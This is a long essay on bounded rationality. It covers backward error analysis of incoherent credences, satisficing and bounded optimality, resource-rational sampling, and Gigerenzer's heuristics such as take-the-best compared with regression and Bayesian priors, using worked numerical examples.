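The builder's rounding error has the same effect as a small mistake in measuring the floor. Fillion and Corless (2014), in *On the epistemological analysis of modeling and computational error*, generalise this by treating errors of calculation as errors in a scientific model. For both kinds of error, a scientist then needs to ask only whether the modified model is still a good enough model of what she is studying. They think this analysis goes beyond the logic and probability that philosophers usually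 use to describe scientific method, and could change our view of how science ought to work.

In Norton's terms, backward error analysis turns an approximation into an idealisation. The number 1.4142 is only approximately the side of the builder's floor, but it is exactly the side of a slightly different floor. Norton thought that introducing an idealisation in this way gained nothing in his main example from statistical physics. It is useful here because the builder can check whether the area of the slightly different floor is within the uncertainty of her measurement.

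*Explanation and abstraction from a backward-error analytic perspective* also applies the method to explanation, using backward error and conditioning to decide which simplified models are just as good as the exact one. A physicist might explain the falling stone's speed by ignoring air resistance. If the resistance is too small for her to measure, and small changes in it make little difference to the fall, the simpler model is as good an explanation as the complicated one, and may be better because it leaves out what didn't matter.

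Exact formulas can also mislead people who have to calculate with them. Fillion and Bangu (2015), in *Numerical Methods, Complexity, and Epistemic Hierarchies*, imagine that Fred and Ginger solve the same problem and write the solution in different ways:

f(x) = x(√(x + 1) − √x) and g(x) = x / (√(x + 1) + √x).

Fred's and Ginger's formulas define the same function. But if x is 500 and each step keeps six digits, Fred gets 11.1500, while Ginger gets about the correct value, 11.1748. Fred loses most of his accuracy by subtracting two nearly equal numbers. An ideal mathematician with unlimited digits would find the two formulas equally good.

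Fillion and Bangu use such cases to criticise philosophers who picture a scientist as an ideal agent with unlimited powers of calculation. They quote Turing, who said it is often useful to assume that a mind sees every consequence of a fact at once, but warned that people too easily forget the assumption is false. The ideal supplied the correct value in their example, so the example doesn't refute it. But the ideal cannot explain why anyone should prefer Ginger's formula unless we add a description of the calculator.

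### Where beliefs are different

Some Bayesian calculations fit the builder's standard well. For the patient who tested positive for a rare disease, the exact probability of having it is 0.991%. Rounding this to 1% gives the exact answer for a disease that affects 0.1009% of people instead of 0.1%, and surely nobody knows the prevalence that precisely. The method can also expose a bad answer. In the burglary case, variational inference gave a probability near 1 that the first suspect was guilty. That would be the exact answer only if the odds between the two suspects were about 25 million to one instead of even.

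The comparison works less well for Ruth's original opinions, which made the government 60% likely to win when her other numbers implied 50%. If the 60% is the answer to a calculation, we can make it exactly right by changing her chance of a recession, for a backward error of 25 points, or the government's chance of winning without a recession, for an error of 20. Corless and Fillion note that there is a similar choice whenever the data have several parts. The builder at least knows that the area is her data and the side is what she wants to find, whereas Ruth has no such reason to treat the 60% as the answer, since she may be more confident in it than in the numbers it is supposed to follow from.

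Ruth's 50% for a recession also isn't a measurement. A survey's estimate of a disease's prevalence can be off by some amount because the prevalence has a true value, but on many Bayesian views there is no correct credence that Ruth was trying to estimate. One could say instead that her opinion is vague, and that anything from 45% to 55% would express it equally well. Small inconsistencies might then be harmless, but vagueness of that size would not justify a backward error of 20 points.

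A deeper difference is that the builder can ignore the later digits of her answer because she has a view about how far wrong her measurement might be. "Give or take 0.001" is a rough statement about probabilities, and the Bayesian ideal is a theory of how such statements should fit together. Anyone who wants to dismiss small departures from coherence in the same way has to say how uncertain people's opinions are and why that much uncertainty is reasonable. It is hard to see how they could do that without using some of the theory they hoped to replace.

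## Should the best procedure under limits replace perfect rationality as the standard?

Suppose you need a hotel room for a conference. You decide that it must cost less than $150, be within five miles of the venue, have at least three stars and include breakfast. You look at rooms one at a time and book the first that meets all four conditions. The economist Herbert Simon called this satisficing. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bounded Rationality*, Simon introduced the term "bounded rationality" for his case against the perfectly rational "economic man" of neoclassical economics. He wanted economists to study agents with the information and computing power that real organisms have.

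Satisficing saves work because the length of the search depends on how common acceptable rooms are. If one room in twenty will do, you will look at about twenty rooms, whether the city has two thousand or twenty thousand. But satisficing sometimes leads to a bad choice. Thorstad (2022), in *Two paradoxes of bounded rationality*, points out that you might pass up an excellent $100 room because it is six miles away, and then book a barely adequate one at the top of your price range.

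Simon's rule also leaves open where to set the conditions. In 1971 the statistician I. J. Good described a standard that settles this, "the maximization of expected utility taking into account deliberation costs", which he called type II rationality. Type I rationality is ordinary maximisation, which ignores the time and effort of thinking. Suppose each room is equally likely to be worth anything from 0 to 100 to you, and looking at one takes time and trouble worth 2. The best rule is to book the first room worth at least 80. If you had found one worth exactly 80, another look would have a one in five chance of finding something better, by 10 on average, so the expected gain would be 2, equal to the time and trouble of looking. On average you will look at five rooms and book one worth 90, which leaves 80 after subtracting the time and trouble of the search. Someone who compared 200 rooms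 would find one worth about 99.5, but the search would take time and trouble worth 400.

Type II rationality and well-judged satisficing are the same in this problem, but they differ in harder ones. A type II chess player with a minute to move would spend it on whichever calculations lead to the best move. Working out which calculations those are can be harder than finding the move.

### The best program for a machine

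In 1995 the computer scientists Russell and Subramanian, in *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents*, proposed looking for the best program instead of the best action or the best piece of deliberation. If a machine M runs a program l, the value of the program is

V(l, M) = Σ p(e) U(l, M, e),

where the sum covers every environment e that the machine might face, p(e) is the probability of e, and U is the utility of everything that happens when M runs l in e. The bounded-optimal program is the one with the highest V among all the programs that M can run. A perfectly rational agent maximises the same quantity over every conceivable way of responding to what it perceives, whether or not any machine could respond that way in time.

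A chess program that searched every line to the end of the game would always find the right move, but might take 10⁵⁰ times too long. Russell and Subramanian call such a program calculatively rational, because it eventually returns the choice that would have been best when it started. In a tournament, it would run out of time and lose every game. Bounded optimality avoids this problem by treating the clock as part of the environment, so running out of time lowers a program's score. A computer with 8 megabytes of memory can hold only a finite number of different programs, though that number has about 20 million digits. At least one of them therefore has the highest expected score against a given set of opponents, even if nobody knows which.

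Limits can also change what kind of behaviour is best. In the prisoner's dilemma, each of two players does better by betraying the other, whatever the other does, but both do better if neither betrays than if both do. If perfectly rational players know that they will play exactly a hundred rounds, they betray each other in every one, because they reason backwards from the last. Russell and Subramanian cite a theorem, stated by the game theorist Abraham Neyman in 1985, about players that are simple machines. If each machine has fewer than exponentially many internal states in the number of rounds, there is an equilibrium in which they mostly cooperate. In that equilibrium, they do better than perfect reasoners would, with a strategy that does not approximate the perfect reasoners' strategy.

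To construct a program they could prove was bounded-optimal, Russell and Subramanian used a much simpler kind of machine. It has a stock of procedures, each with a fixed running time and an expected quality, and runs some of them one after another. At the deadline, it acts on the best answer so far. Suppose one procedure takes 2 seconds and has a quality of 0.2, another takes 5 seconds for 0.5, and a third takes 7 seconds for 0.7. If the deadline is known to be in 8 seconds, the machine should run only the third. But if the deadline is equally likely to fall at any time in the next 10 seconds, the third has only a 30% chance of finishing in time, so running it alone gives an expected quality of 0.21. Running the second alone gives 0.25, as does running the first and then the second.

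Sequences of procedures do better when there are more procedures to choose from. Russell and Subramanian simulated a mail sorter that has to read each address before the next letter arrives. It had 40 neural networks, and the slower ones were more accurate. At the best arrival rate, about six letters a minute, the optimal sequence of networks performed about 7% better than the best single network on the same hardware. The sequence's advantage grew as the letters arrived less regularly.

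### When nobody knows the deadline

A program that is exactly optimal on one machine may not be on a slightly faster one. Russell and Subramanian therefore define a looser property, asymptotic bounded optimality. A program l has it if there are constants k and n₀ such that

V\*(l, kM, n) ≥ V\*(l′, M, n) for every program l′ and every n > n₀,

where V\* is the program's lowest value in any environment of complexity n, and kM is a machine k times as fast as M. In other words, once problems are complex enough, l on the faster machine does at least as well in the worst case as any rival on the original. Computer scientists allow the same slack when they call an algorithm optimal. The definition puts no ceiling on k, so a program that needed a machine a billion times faster would qualify. Russell and Subramanian accept that an enormous k would make the property worthless.

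In their main construction, k can be as small as 4. The construction covers the case where nobody knows when the deadline will come, or even how likely it is to come at any given time. It starts with a time ε shorter than any procedure takes, finds the best program for each of the deadlines ε, 2ε, 4ε, 8ε and so on, and runs these programs one after another. If the actual deadline comes at time t, the first deadline on the list that is at least t is less than 2t, and the deadlines up to and including it add up to less than 4t. A machine four times as fast will therefore have finished that program by t, and no program on the original machine can have a better answer ready by then. If the programs on the list are only asymptotically optimal, each with its own constant, the machine must be faster by a factor of four times the largest constant.

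With the three procedures above and ε equal to one second, the list is to do nothing, run the first procedure, run it again, and then run the third. On the faster machine, this gives an answer of quality 0.2 after half a second and 0.7 after 2.75 seconds. The best sequence on the original machine reaches 0.2 after 2 seconds and 0.5 after 7, so it is behind whenever the interruption comes. Much of this advantage comes from the faster machine. If the deadline is equally likely to fall at any time in 10 seconds, the doubling program scores 0.55 on the faster machine, while a program designed for that machine and that deadline would score 0.58. Not knowing how the deadlines are distributed therefore lowers the score by only 0.03 here.

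Something still has to determine when the program stops. If a signal marks the deadline, the program stops then. If each second costs money, somebody has to set a target quality at which it stops, so a satisficing rule reappears as part of an optimal design.

### One sample or many?

Psychologists have applied the same idea to people. Lieder and Griffiths (2020), in *Resource-rational analysis*, combine bounded optimality with rational analysis, an older method in which a researcher works out the best solution to a problem the mind faces and predicts that people will behave accordingly. They add the mind's limited operations and the resources these use, then look for the best strategy that uses only those operations. They intend the method both to establish how people should think and to suggest how they do. Levy objects to it as an account of epistemic rationality but allows that it may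 be sound as a scientific method. Lieder, Callaway and Griffiths (2026), in *The Rational Use of Cognitive Resources*, also use the approach to improve people's decisions.

The best-known application concerns samples, such as the remembered cases that lead people to call a distant tree a pine or a birch. Vul, Goodman and colleagues (2014), in *One and Done?*, ask how many samples a person should take before choosing between two options. If p is the probability that the better option is right, and q is the probability that most of the samples favour it, the person will be right with probability

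qp + (1 − q)(1 − p).

Suppose p is 0.9. A single sample favours the better option 90% of the time, so the person is right 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 82% of the time. A majority of three samples favours it 97.2% of the time, which makes her right about 87.8% of the time. Even an exact calculation would be right only 90% of the time.

Now suppose each sample takes one second, a right answer earns 1, a wrong answer loses 1, and the person faces one such choice after another. The last two columns show her average winnings per hour if acting on each decision takes 5 or 20 seconds.

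| Samples | Right answers | Winnings, 5 seconds to act | Winnings, 20 seconds to act |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 82% | 384 | 110 |
| 3 | 87.8% | 340 | 118 |
| 5 | 89.3% | 283 | 113 |

If acting takes 5 seconds, she should take one sample, because taking three would reduce her decisions from 600 an hour to 450. Calculating the exact answer would be worthwhile only if it took her less than 2.5 seconds. If acting takes 20 seconds, the extra samples slow her down proportionately less, and taking three is best.

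People do not usually know p in advance. Vul and colleagues average over all its possible values and find that, with these payoffs, one sample is best whenever acting takes less than about ten times as long as sampling. If mistakes carry no penalty and a sample takes as long as acting, guessing is best. In 100 seconds, a person could make 100 guesses and expect to get 50 right, or make 50 decisions with one sample each and get at most 50 right.

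The theory also predicts that people will take more samples when more is at stake. To test this, Vul and colleagues reanalysed 25 published studies in which people repeatedly guessed which of two outcomes would occur. They inferred the number of samples from how often people chose the likelier outcome, and compared that number with how much people could gain by always choosing the likelier outcome. The correlation was 0.61 (95% confidence interval 0.28 to 0.81). This is good evidence that people choose more carefully when they have more to gain, but weaker evidence that they do so by sampling, because no one measured the number of samples directly.

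The result also depends on samples being quick to produce and outcomes being similarly important. Vul and colleagues assume that each sample comes from the exact posterior, but a typical program may need many steps to produce one. They also discuss Russian roulette, where one chamber in six holds a bullet. A person who imagines one spin will overlook the bullet five times in six, and would have to imagine 17 spins to have a 95% chance of noticing it. Vul and colleagues suggest that people might deliberately oversample outcomes with extreme consequences, which would also explain why such outcomes come to mind so easily.

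### Comparing samplers with other programs

In *Toward Boundedly Rational Analysis*, Icard (2014) objects that Vul and colleagues compare samplers only with other samplers. To show that deciding from one sample is the best a limited mind can do, they would also have to compare it with methods that don't use sampling. Icard proposes ranking all programs by the expected utility of the choices they make, minus an expected penalty for the computing resources they use. He warns that the top-ranked program may not resemble a perfect Bayesian, or even an approximation to one.

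In one of his simulations, programs processed a series of objects and then predicted a hidden feature of a new one. Some programs inferred possible groupings of the objects. A much simpler one recorded which feature had occurred most often with each combination of the other features, and chose at random when a combination was new. After three objects, the simple program was right 56.1% of the time, and a program that tracked ten possible groupings was right 60.8% of the time. After 30 objects, the scores were 65.4% and 66.2%, and the simple program had overtaken those that tracked one, two or five groupings. Deducting even a small amount from the scores for computing would make the simple program the best.

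In another of Icard's examples, an agent estimates a quantity from a noisy reading. The Bayesian answer is a fixed number plus a fixed multiple of the reading. An agent can learn these two numbers by trial and error, without having any credences. After about 100,000 trials, it will do as well as an agent who knows all the probabilities. Icard thinks approximately Bayesian methods are worth the resources they use when agents face many different problems or have little experience of each.

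Icard also tested whether it helps to think about how much to think. He simulated 100,000 decisions with outcomes worth up to 100, and each sample lowered the score by an amount that varied from one decision to the next. Programs that always took the same number of samples scored between 61.1, for nine samples, and 67.4, for two or three. Another program used a crude rule to choose the number based on the deduction per sample, from 1 sample when the deduction was large to 15 when it was small. It scored 68.5 even when Icard deducted the equivalent of an extra sample for applying the rule, and 70.6 when he didn't.

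### Deciding how to decide

If deciding how much to think also takes time and effort, it seems that someone should first decide whether that is worth doing. Thorstad illustrates this problem with saving for retirement. Before choosing an amount, you have to choose a method for choosing it, and before that, a method for choosing the method. The economist John Conlisk, who surveyed the case for bounded rationality in 1996, saw this regress as a serious obstacle to treating the effort of thinking as one more item in an ordinary maximisation problem.

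Barton Lipman, another economist, proved in 1991 that under certain conditions the series of problems converges on a single problem that includes all the options at every level. One can then define the rational choice as the best option in that problem. But reaching it typically takes uncountably many steps, and Thorstad doubts that the result is very relevant to limited people. The political theorist Jon Elster suggested stopping at some level and satisficing. Thorstad replies that satisficing needs conditions and an order of search, and that people often deliberate about these too.

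Thorstad's own solution gives each level a separate standard. Booking a room is rational if no other room has a higher expected utility. Satisficing is rational if no other way of choosing has a higher expected utility, after counting the time and effort each takes. You can therefore choose a room irrationally by a rational method. The levels do not need a joint solution, and people probably face only the first few, because they can't do anything useful at the higher ones.

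Simon thought instead that behaviour is rational in the relevant sense if it results from appropriate deliberation. Thorstad's best argument against this uses a well-known puzzle in which a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Many intelligent people quickly answer that the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5. Checking every quick answer would waste a lot of time, so their policy about when to check may be reasonable. If Simon's view is extended to such policies, the answer of 10 cents would also be rational, which is hard to accept.

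Russell and Subramanian avoid the regress in a different way, by judging the program as a whole. If part of a program decides how long the rest should run, the time it takes to decide counts too, as does the time taken by any part that supervises it. Each program then has a definite value, however many levels it contains. Icard's price-checking program outperformed its rivals without anyone having to show that its rule had been chosen in the best way. The regress remains for a designer who wants to find the best program and must decide how long to search.

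### Can any behaviour be called optimal?

In the sampling table, taking one sample is optimal if acting takes 5 seconds, and taking three is optimal if acting takes 20. A psychologist free to choose the action time could call either choice optimal. *Information-Theoretic Bounded Rationality* (Ortega, Braun and colleagues, 2015) makes the general point that one can invent a quantity that any given behaviour maximises. Calling behaviour optimal therefore means nothing until someone specifies what it is optimal for and what resources it uses.

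The remedy is to settle the costs before looking at the behaviour. Vul and colleagues suggest that acting takes about ten times as long as sampling in a typical experiment, since a trial lasts a few seconds and considering a possibility may take a few hundred milliseconds. They admit this is speculation. Icard's *Bayes, Bounds, and Rational Analysis* (2018) bases an account of costs on thermodynamics, which at least has support from outside psychology. Thorstad proposes counting only the limits of a person's fixed cognitive architecture, which would also stop theorists from inventing a new limit for each mistake.

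A theory that fixes the costs of thinking can be proved wrong. If people had taken fewer samples when the stakes were higher, Vul and colleagues would have had to give up their explanation or find a new cost to save it. The cost of thinking also can't explain some errors. When people lift two objects of equal weight but different sizes, the smaller one usually feels heavier. People expect larger things to weigh more, so combining that expectation with what they feel should make the larger object seem heavier. A shortage of time or memory could explain why they use the expectation too little, but not why their judgement moves in the opposite direction.

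### Finding the best program

Bounded optimality is attainable by definition, as Lieder and Griffiths say, in the sense that the machine could run the best program, but someone still has to find that program. Even for the simple mail sorter, 40 networks can form more than a trillion sequences that run from worse to better. If the deadline is equally likely to fall at any point in a long interval, Russell and Subramanian can find the best sequence in a number of steps that grows with the square of the number of networks. For arbitrary deadlines, they report John Binder's result that any method that must look up the deadline probabilities one at a time may need exponentially many look-ups. Nobody has a practical method for finding the best of all the programs a computer could run.

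The objection is therefore correct about the exact optimum, which most designers can't find, just as most agents can't be perfectly rational. But designers can often build a program whose value is close to the optimum's. Suppose a sorter learns its networks from examples. If each network is at most 0.02 worse than the best one with the same running time, and the estimate of its quality is off by at most 0.01, then the designer's sequence will be at most 0.04 worse than the best possible. Russell and Subramanian prove in general that the loss is at most the first error plus twice the second. A designer can also compare two programs by running both on many problems, as Icard did, without knowing how far either is from the best.

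### What is left of perfect rationality?

The first of the three questions about displacement is whether people can state the new standard without the old ideal. They can, because bounded optimality compares programs only with other programs that the same machine can run. The third was whether the ideal still settles any comparison between the available options. Ranking programs by how far their value falls short of a perfectly rational agent's gives the same order as ranking them by value alone, because each value is subtracted from the same number. Ranking them by how closely their choices resemble perfect ones would put the endless chess search first. Perfect rationality does set a limit on what any improvement could achieve. Someone who is right 82% of the time, when an exact calculation would be right 90% of the time, knows that better thinking can add at most eight percentage points.

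The remaining question is whether people can justify the standard without the ideal. This is harder because V contains probabilities, though they need not be the agent's own. Icard (2023) notes in *Resource Rationality* that the probabilities and utilities may belong to the theorist assessing the agent, who could even use a different rule from expected utility, such as one based on regret. A post office can get its probabilities from records of when letters arrive, and the doubling program needs no probabilities for the deadline, because it is ahead whenever the deadline comes.

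In most cases, though, one program does better in some environments and another does better in others, so somebody has to weigh the environments. Suppose a postmaster thinks a letter is more likely to be both handwritten and foreign than to be handwritten, which is the mistake people make in the Linda problem. He would prefer a program that reads only handwritten foreign letters to one that reads all handwritten letters, although the second does at least as well on every letter. The postmaster needs coherent credences to choose well between programs, even though the sorter doesn't need them.

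Perfect rationality is therefore no longer the right goal for the agent, but expected utility is still the usual standard for judging its program. Thorstad would also judge single choices by expected utility, because on his view you should have booked the $100 room even if it was sensible to stop looking.

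## Can a simple rule beat the ideal, or only approximate it?

Taking one sample instead of three could be the best policy because the extra accuracy wasn't worth the extra time. Most defences of mental shortcuts are likewise based on the idea that more thought would give a better answer but take too long. The psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer disputes the assumption that more thought gives a better answer. He thinks a rule that ignores most of the available information can predict better than a method that uses all of it, even when getting and processing the information takes no time or effort.

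In *Homo Heuristicus*, Gigerenzer and Brighton (2009) object to the common view that heuristics, or rules of thumb, are second-best approximations to an optimal calculation. They call a heuristic ecologically rational if it suits the environment in which someone uses it, and hold that no heuristic is good or bad in itself. In *Environments That Make Us Smart*, Todd and Gigerenzer call a person's stock of such rules an "adaptive toolbox".

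### Deciding for one reason

The best-studied of these rules is take-the-best, which predicts which of two things scores higher on some measure. It goes through a list of cues, usually yes-or-no facts, in order of validity, stops at the first cue on which the two things differ, and chooses whichever thing that cue favours. A cue's validity is the proportion of correct answers it gives when the two things differ on it.

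*One-Reason Decision Making* (Gigerenzer, Martignon and colleagues, 2008) applies the rule to homelessness in American cities. In the table below, 1 marks a value that usually goes with more homelessness.

| Cue, most valid first | Los Angeles | Chicago | New York | New Orleans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rent control | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Few vacant homes | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Warm climate | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
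| High unemployment | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| High poverty | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Little public housing | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Homeless people per million | 10,526 | 6,618 | 5,024 | 2,671 |

Suppose someone compares Chicago with New Orleans. Neither has rent control, so she checks vacant homes next. The cities differ there, so she correctly chooses Chicago without looking at the climate, which favours New Orleans. When she compares Chicago with New York, she stops at rent control and wrongly chooses New York. She gets five of the six possible pairs right, as would someone who used tallying, which means counting the 1s for each city and choosing the city with the higher total.

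In 1999 Jean Czerlinski, Gigerenzer and Daniel Goldstein compared these rules with multiple regression, a standard statistical method that gives each cue the weight that best fits the data. They used 20 data sets on subjects such as house prices, professors' salaries, ozone levels and school drop-out rates. They fitted each method to half of the cases and tested it on the other half.

| Method | Cues used, on average | Correct on old data | Correct on new data |
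|---|---|---|---|
| Take-the-best | 2.4 | 75% | 71% |
| Tallying | 7.7 | 73% | 69% |
| Multiple regression | 7.7 | 77% | 68% |

Regression fitted the old data best but predicted the new data worst. Few people expected this. When Gigerenzer's group asked audiences to predict the result, experienced decision theorists consistently guessed that take-the-best would score 5 to 10 percentage points below regression.

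Multiple regression is a common way of using all the information, but it is not ideal Bayesian inference, so its loss to take-the-best does not show that a simple rule can beat the Bayesian ideal. Gigerenzer and colleagues also compared take-the-best with a Bayesian network that estimated how the cues depended on each other and took days to compute. The network predicted better, though by no more than three percentage points on average.

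### Why ignoring information can help

Gigerenzer and Brighton explain the result with a standard formula from statistics:

total error = bias² + variance + noise.

Bias is the difference between the truth and a method's average prediction over all the samples it might have learned from. Variance is how much its predictions change from one sample to another. Noise is the part of the outcome that no method could predict.

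Suppose Ruth is starting a new job and wants to predict how long her journey to work will take. A friend says 30 minutes. The true average is 33, and single journeys have a variance of 36. After three journeys, she could keep her friend's figure, use the average of her journeys so far, or take the midpoint between those two figures.

| Prediction | Bias² | Variance | Noise | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
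| Friend's figure | 9 | 0 | 36 | 45 |
| Average of three journeys | 0 | 12 | 36 | 48 |
| Midpoint | 2.25 | 3 | 36 | 41.25 |

The friend's figure is wrong, but it does better than the average of three journeys because it doesn't depend on which three days Ruth happened to travel. After nine journeys, the variance of the average would fall from 12 to 4 and its total error would be 40, so she should stop relying on her friend alone.

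Regression can represent almost any pattern, so its bias is low, but with little data it also fits accidents of the sample. Gigerenzer and Brighton argue that take-the-best can't owe its success to lower bias, since its more flexible rivals can reproduce any pattern of answers it gives, so its advantage must come from lower variance. They support this by changing only the order of the cues. Take-the-best ranks each cue without regard to the others, while a "greedy" version ranks each cue by how well it does on the pairs that earlier cues left undecided. The greedy version uses more information and fits old data better, but when predicting the populations of German cities, it was less accurate on new data than take-the-best and only about as accurate as the more complicated methods.

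The advantage depends on the environment. Gigerenzer and Brighton also compared the two versions in two artificial environments where take-the-best had no bias. It won in one and lost in the other, almost entirely because of differences in variance. It lost in an environment that should suit it, where each cue is more important than all the later ones combined. If the order of the cues is known, no weighted sum of them can beat take-the-best there. But the order has to be learned from a sample, and the greedy version learned it more reliably.

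A one-reason rule and a weighted sum often give the same answer. Gigerenzer's group cites a study of 51 environments in which 90% to 97% of comparisons met at least one condition that guarantees that they agree.

### A heuristic as a very stubborn Bayesian

In Ruth's case, the midpoint did better than either extreme, and a Bayesian can explain why. Suppose that before her first journey Ruth's credences about the average journey time form a bell curve centred on 30, with a variance of 9. If she conditionalises after three journeys, she gives the journeys a weight of 3/7 and her friend's figure a weight of 4/7, which reduces the total error to about 41.1. She would have ignored the journeys if her prior had been extremely narrow, and her friend if it had been extremely wide.

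Parpart, Jones and Love, in *Heuristics as Bayesian inference under extreme priors*, construct a similar scale with tallying at one end and regression at the other. They start from ridge regression, which chooses the cue weights w₁, …, wₘ that minimise

(sum of squared errors on the old data) + θ(w₁² + … + wₘ²).

The second term penalises large weights. It has the same effect as a bell-shaped prior centred on zero for each weight, and a larger θ means a narrower prior. Parpart and colleagues also assume that people know which direction each cue points in. As the prior narrows, all the weights shrink towards zero, but their ratios approach 1. Only the ratios matter when comparing two objects, so the method comes to make the same choices as tallying.

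Parpart and colleagues tested the whole scale on the same 20 data sets. An intermediate prior predicted best on every one, whatever the size of the training sample. Regression also did better than tallying in these tests, where the researchers supplied the direction of each cue. The earlier result had depended partly on regression getting some of those directions wrong. They conclude that giving information less weight is better than discarding it.

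Take-the-best fits this picture less well. *Heuristics as Bayesian inference under extreme priors* derives it from a second model, whose prior suppresses information about how the cues are correlated, and a rule that the decision should follow the model's single strongest output. The prior alone doesn't produce one-reason decisions, so the rule is added to reproduce the heuristic, but a Bayesian would need a reason to ignore the other outputs.

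As a person's prior concentrates more tightly around weights of zero, her choices approach tallying. If the prior became "infinitely strong", she would be certain that every weight was zero, and so would think the cues useless. A person could also tally because she was certain that all the cues mattered equally, but few people have grounds for such certainty.

A more practical worry is that one can always find a good prior afterwards. Parpart and colleagues tried many strengths of prior and saw which predicted best, but someone with a new problem has to choose in advance. Statisticians usually choose the strength using data they have held back. In *Robust priors for regularized regression*, Bobadilla-Suarez, Jones and Love (2022) make the choice less risky by centring their priors on the weights that tallying or take-the-best would use, instead of on zero. With 50 training pairs from each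 of the 20 data sets, even the worst choice of strength gave reasonable predictions, because a prior that is too strong leads back to the heuristic, whereas in ordinary ridge regression it can reduce predictions to chance.

The Bayesian reply has led to methods that people can use, so it is more than a redescription after the fact. But these methods are good because of how well their priors fit the environment, not because they are coherent. A prior helps if it fits, and Gigerenzer requires the same of a heuristic. Suppose Ruth's colleague is almost sure that the journey takes 40 minutes, with a prior variance of 1. He is as coherent as Ruth and updates just as carefully, but after the same three journeys his total error is about 78, much worse than if he had copied her friend's figure.

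Whether it is ever best to throw information away remains in dispute. Parpart and colleagues, who argue that it isn't, have the better evidence, at least when a computer can do the calculations. They leave open whether brains can run the intermediate methods. If brains can't, heuristics may be efficient approximations to something better, a view Gigerenzer rejected.

### What incoherence costs

*How Bad Is Incoherence?*, by Arkes, Gigerenzer and Hertwig, examines whether incoherence harms people. One traditional warning is that someone who prefers A to B, B to C and C to A might keep paying a little for each swap until her money runs out, which is known as a money pump. Arkes and colleagues found 107 articles on the subject but no case of this happening to anyone.

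Arkes and colleagues also looked at preference reversals, in which people choose one lottery over another but put a higher price on the one they rejected. Of 1,036 articles, only four tested whether the reversals lost anyone money. In one experiment, where traders exploited the reversals, the rate fell from 33% to below 5% after nine rounds. They then asked about 1,000 researchers for examples of incoherence making people poorer, less healthy or less accurate. They received ten suggestions and thought only one deserved a closer look.

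Arkes and colleagues acknowledge that a lack of evidence that incoherence does harm is not evidence that it is harmless. The four experiments may support the traditional warning about incoherence, since people became more coherent when incoherence was losing them money. The Linda problem also shows that incoherence can do harm without a cunning trader to exploit it. People who bet $10 that Linda is a feminist bank teller, when they could have bet that she is a bank teller, give up some of their chance of winning and get nothing in return. Arkes and colleagues agree that such bets come close to demonstrating harm.

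Their stronger point is that coherence is a poor sign of accuracy. A person who is 99% sure that HIV does not cause AIDS, and 1% sure that it does, is coherent but badly wrong. Someone who is 1% sure that it does not, and 99.9% sure that it does, is incoherent but has a Brier inaccuracy of about 0.0001, compared with 1.96 for the first person.

In *Does consistency predict accuracy of beliefs?*, Berg, Biele and Gigerenzer (2010) surveyed people at an economics conference about the PSA test, which screens for prostate cancer. Those whose answers obeyed Bayes' rule were substantially less accurate than average. As *Consistent Bayesians Are No More Accurate Than Non-Bayesians* points out, nothing in the mathematics requires consistent people to be more accurate. The survey suggests that checking for coherence is a bad way to choose an adviser, but it doesn't contradict the accuracy theorems,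 which are about making one person's credences coherent.

### Trading coherence for accuracy

Thorstad goes further in *The accuracy-coherence tradeoff in cognition*, arguing that limited thinkers often have to choose between ways of thinking that make them more accurate and ways that make them more coherent. Take-the-best can go wrong when a city does well on the most valid cue and badly on everything else. A natural improvement is to keep checking cues until one city is ahead by two. Suppose someone uses this rule to judge which of three cities is largest, where higher scores suggest a larger city.

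| Cue | City A | City B | City C |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Second | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| Third, fourth and fifth | 2 | 1 | 0 |

C leads A by two cues after the second cue, so she judges C larger than A. B gains a two-cue lead over C at the fourth cue, and A gains a two-cue lead over B at the fifth, so she also judges B larger than C and A larger than B. Her three judgements are circular. Take-the-best never produces circular judgements.

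Thorstad does not test whether the new rule is more accurate. He notes that it turns into tallying as the required lead grows, and that tallying often does about as well as regression. But on the 20 data sets, tallying did slightly worse than take-the-best. The new rule with a required lead of two might still beat both, as intermediate priors did. The example therefore shows how a trade-off could arise, but does not establish that there is one in this case.

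His other example involves switching between methods. A shopper chooses a cereal carefully, then buys it out of habit while the box shrinks and the price rises. After some months she reconsiders and switches, though neither cereal has changed since last week. If she had applied one quick rule every week, such as buying the higher-quality cereal, she would have been consistent but would have kept making what was now the worse purchase. Thorstad denies that she has simply changed her mind, because neither her tastes nor her evidence changed that week. But she doesn't hold the two opinions at once, so this is a milder fault than the circular judgments about the three cities.

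All this seems to conflict with the theorem that, for any incoherent credences, some coherent ones dominate them. Suppose the person judging the cities has a credence of 0.8 in each of her three judgements. However the cities rank, one or two of the judgements are true. Lowering each credence to 2/3 would make her coherent and reduce her inaccuracy from 0.72 to 0.67 if two are true, and from 1.32 to 1 if only one is.

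Thorstad answers that the theorem compares states of opinion, while the trade-off is between procedures for forming them. With three cities, the person can notice the circle and correct it, but with 50 she has 1,225 pairs to judge. Her credences are then coherent only if they are a weighted average of possible rankings, of which there are about 3 × 10⁶⁴. The dominating credences exist, but she may have no procedure for finding them. She could switch to take-the-best, which avoids circles, but that would give her different opinions, some better and some worse, and not the ones that dominate her own. Looking for inconsistencies would also take time she could use to learn about the cities.

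Even if she found the dominating credences, she might not give better answers. With credences of 2/3 she would still say that A is larger than B, B than C, and C than A, so she would get as many right as before. The improvement is in how confident she is, which matters if she has to bet at given odds but not if she only has to name the larger city.

### Do heuristics displace the ideal?

People can state the new standard without the ideal, which answers the first question about displacement. Take-the-best has three steps, and its measure of success is the proportion of correct answers on new cases.

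Whether people can justify a simple rule without appealing to the ideal depends on whether they have records of past cases. Czerlinski, Gigerenzer and Goldstein held back half of their cases for testing and counted correct answers, which requires no credences. People can also learn from feedback which rule to use. Gigerenzer and colleagues describe an experiment in which participants judged which of two companies was more creditworthy. Their choices came to match take-the-best more often when the feedback favoured that rule, and less often when the feedback favoured weighing all the cues.

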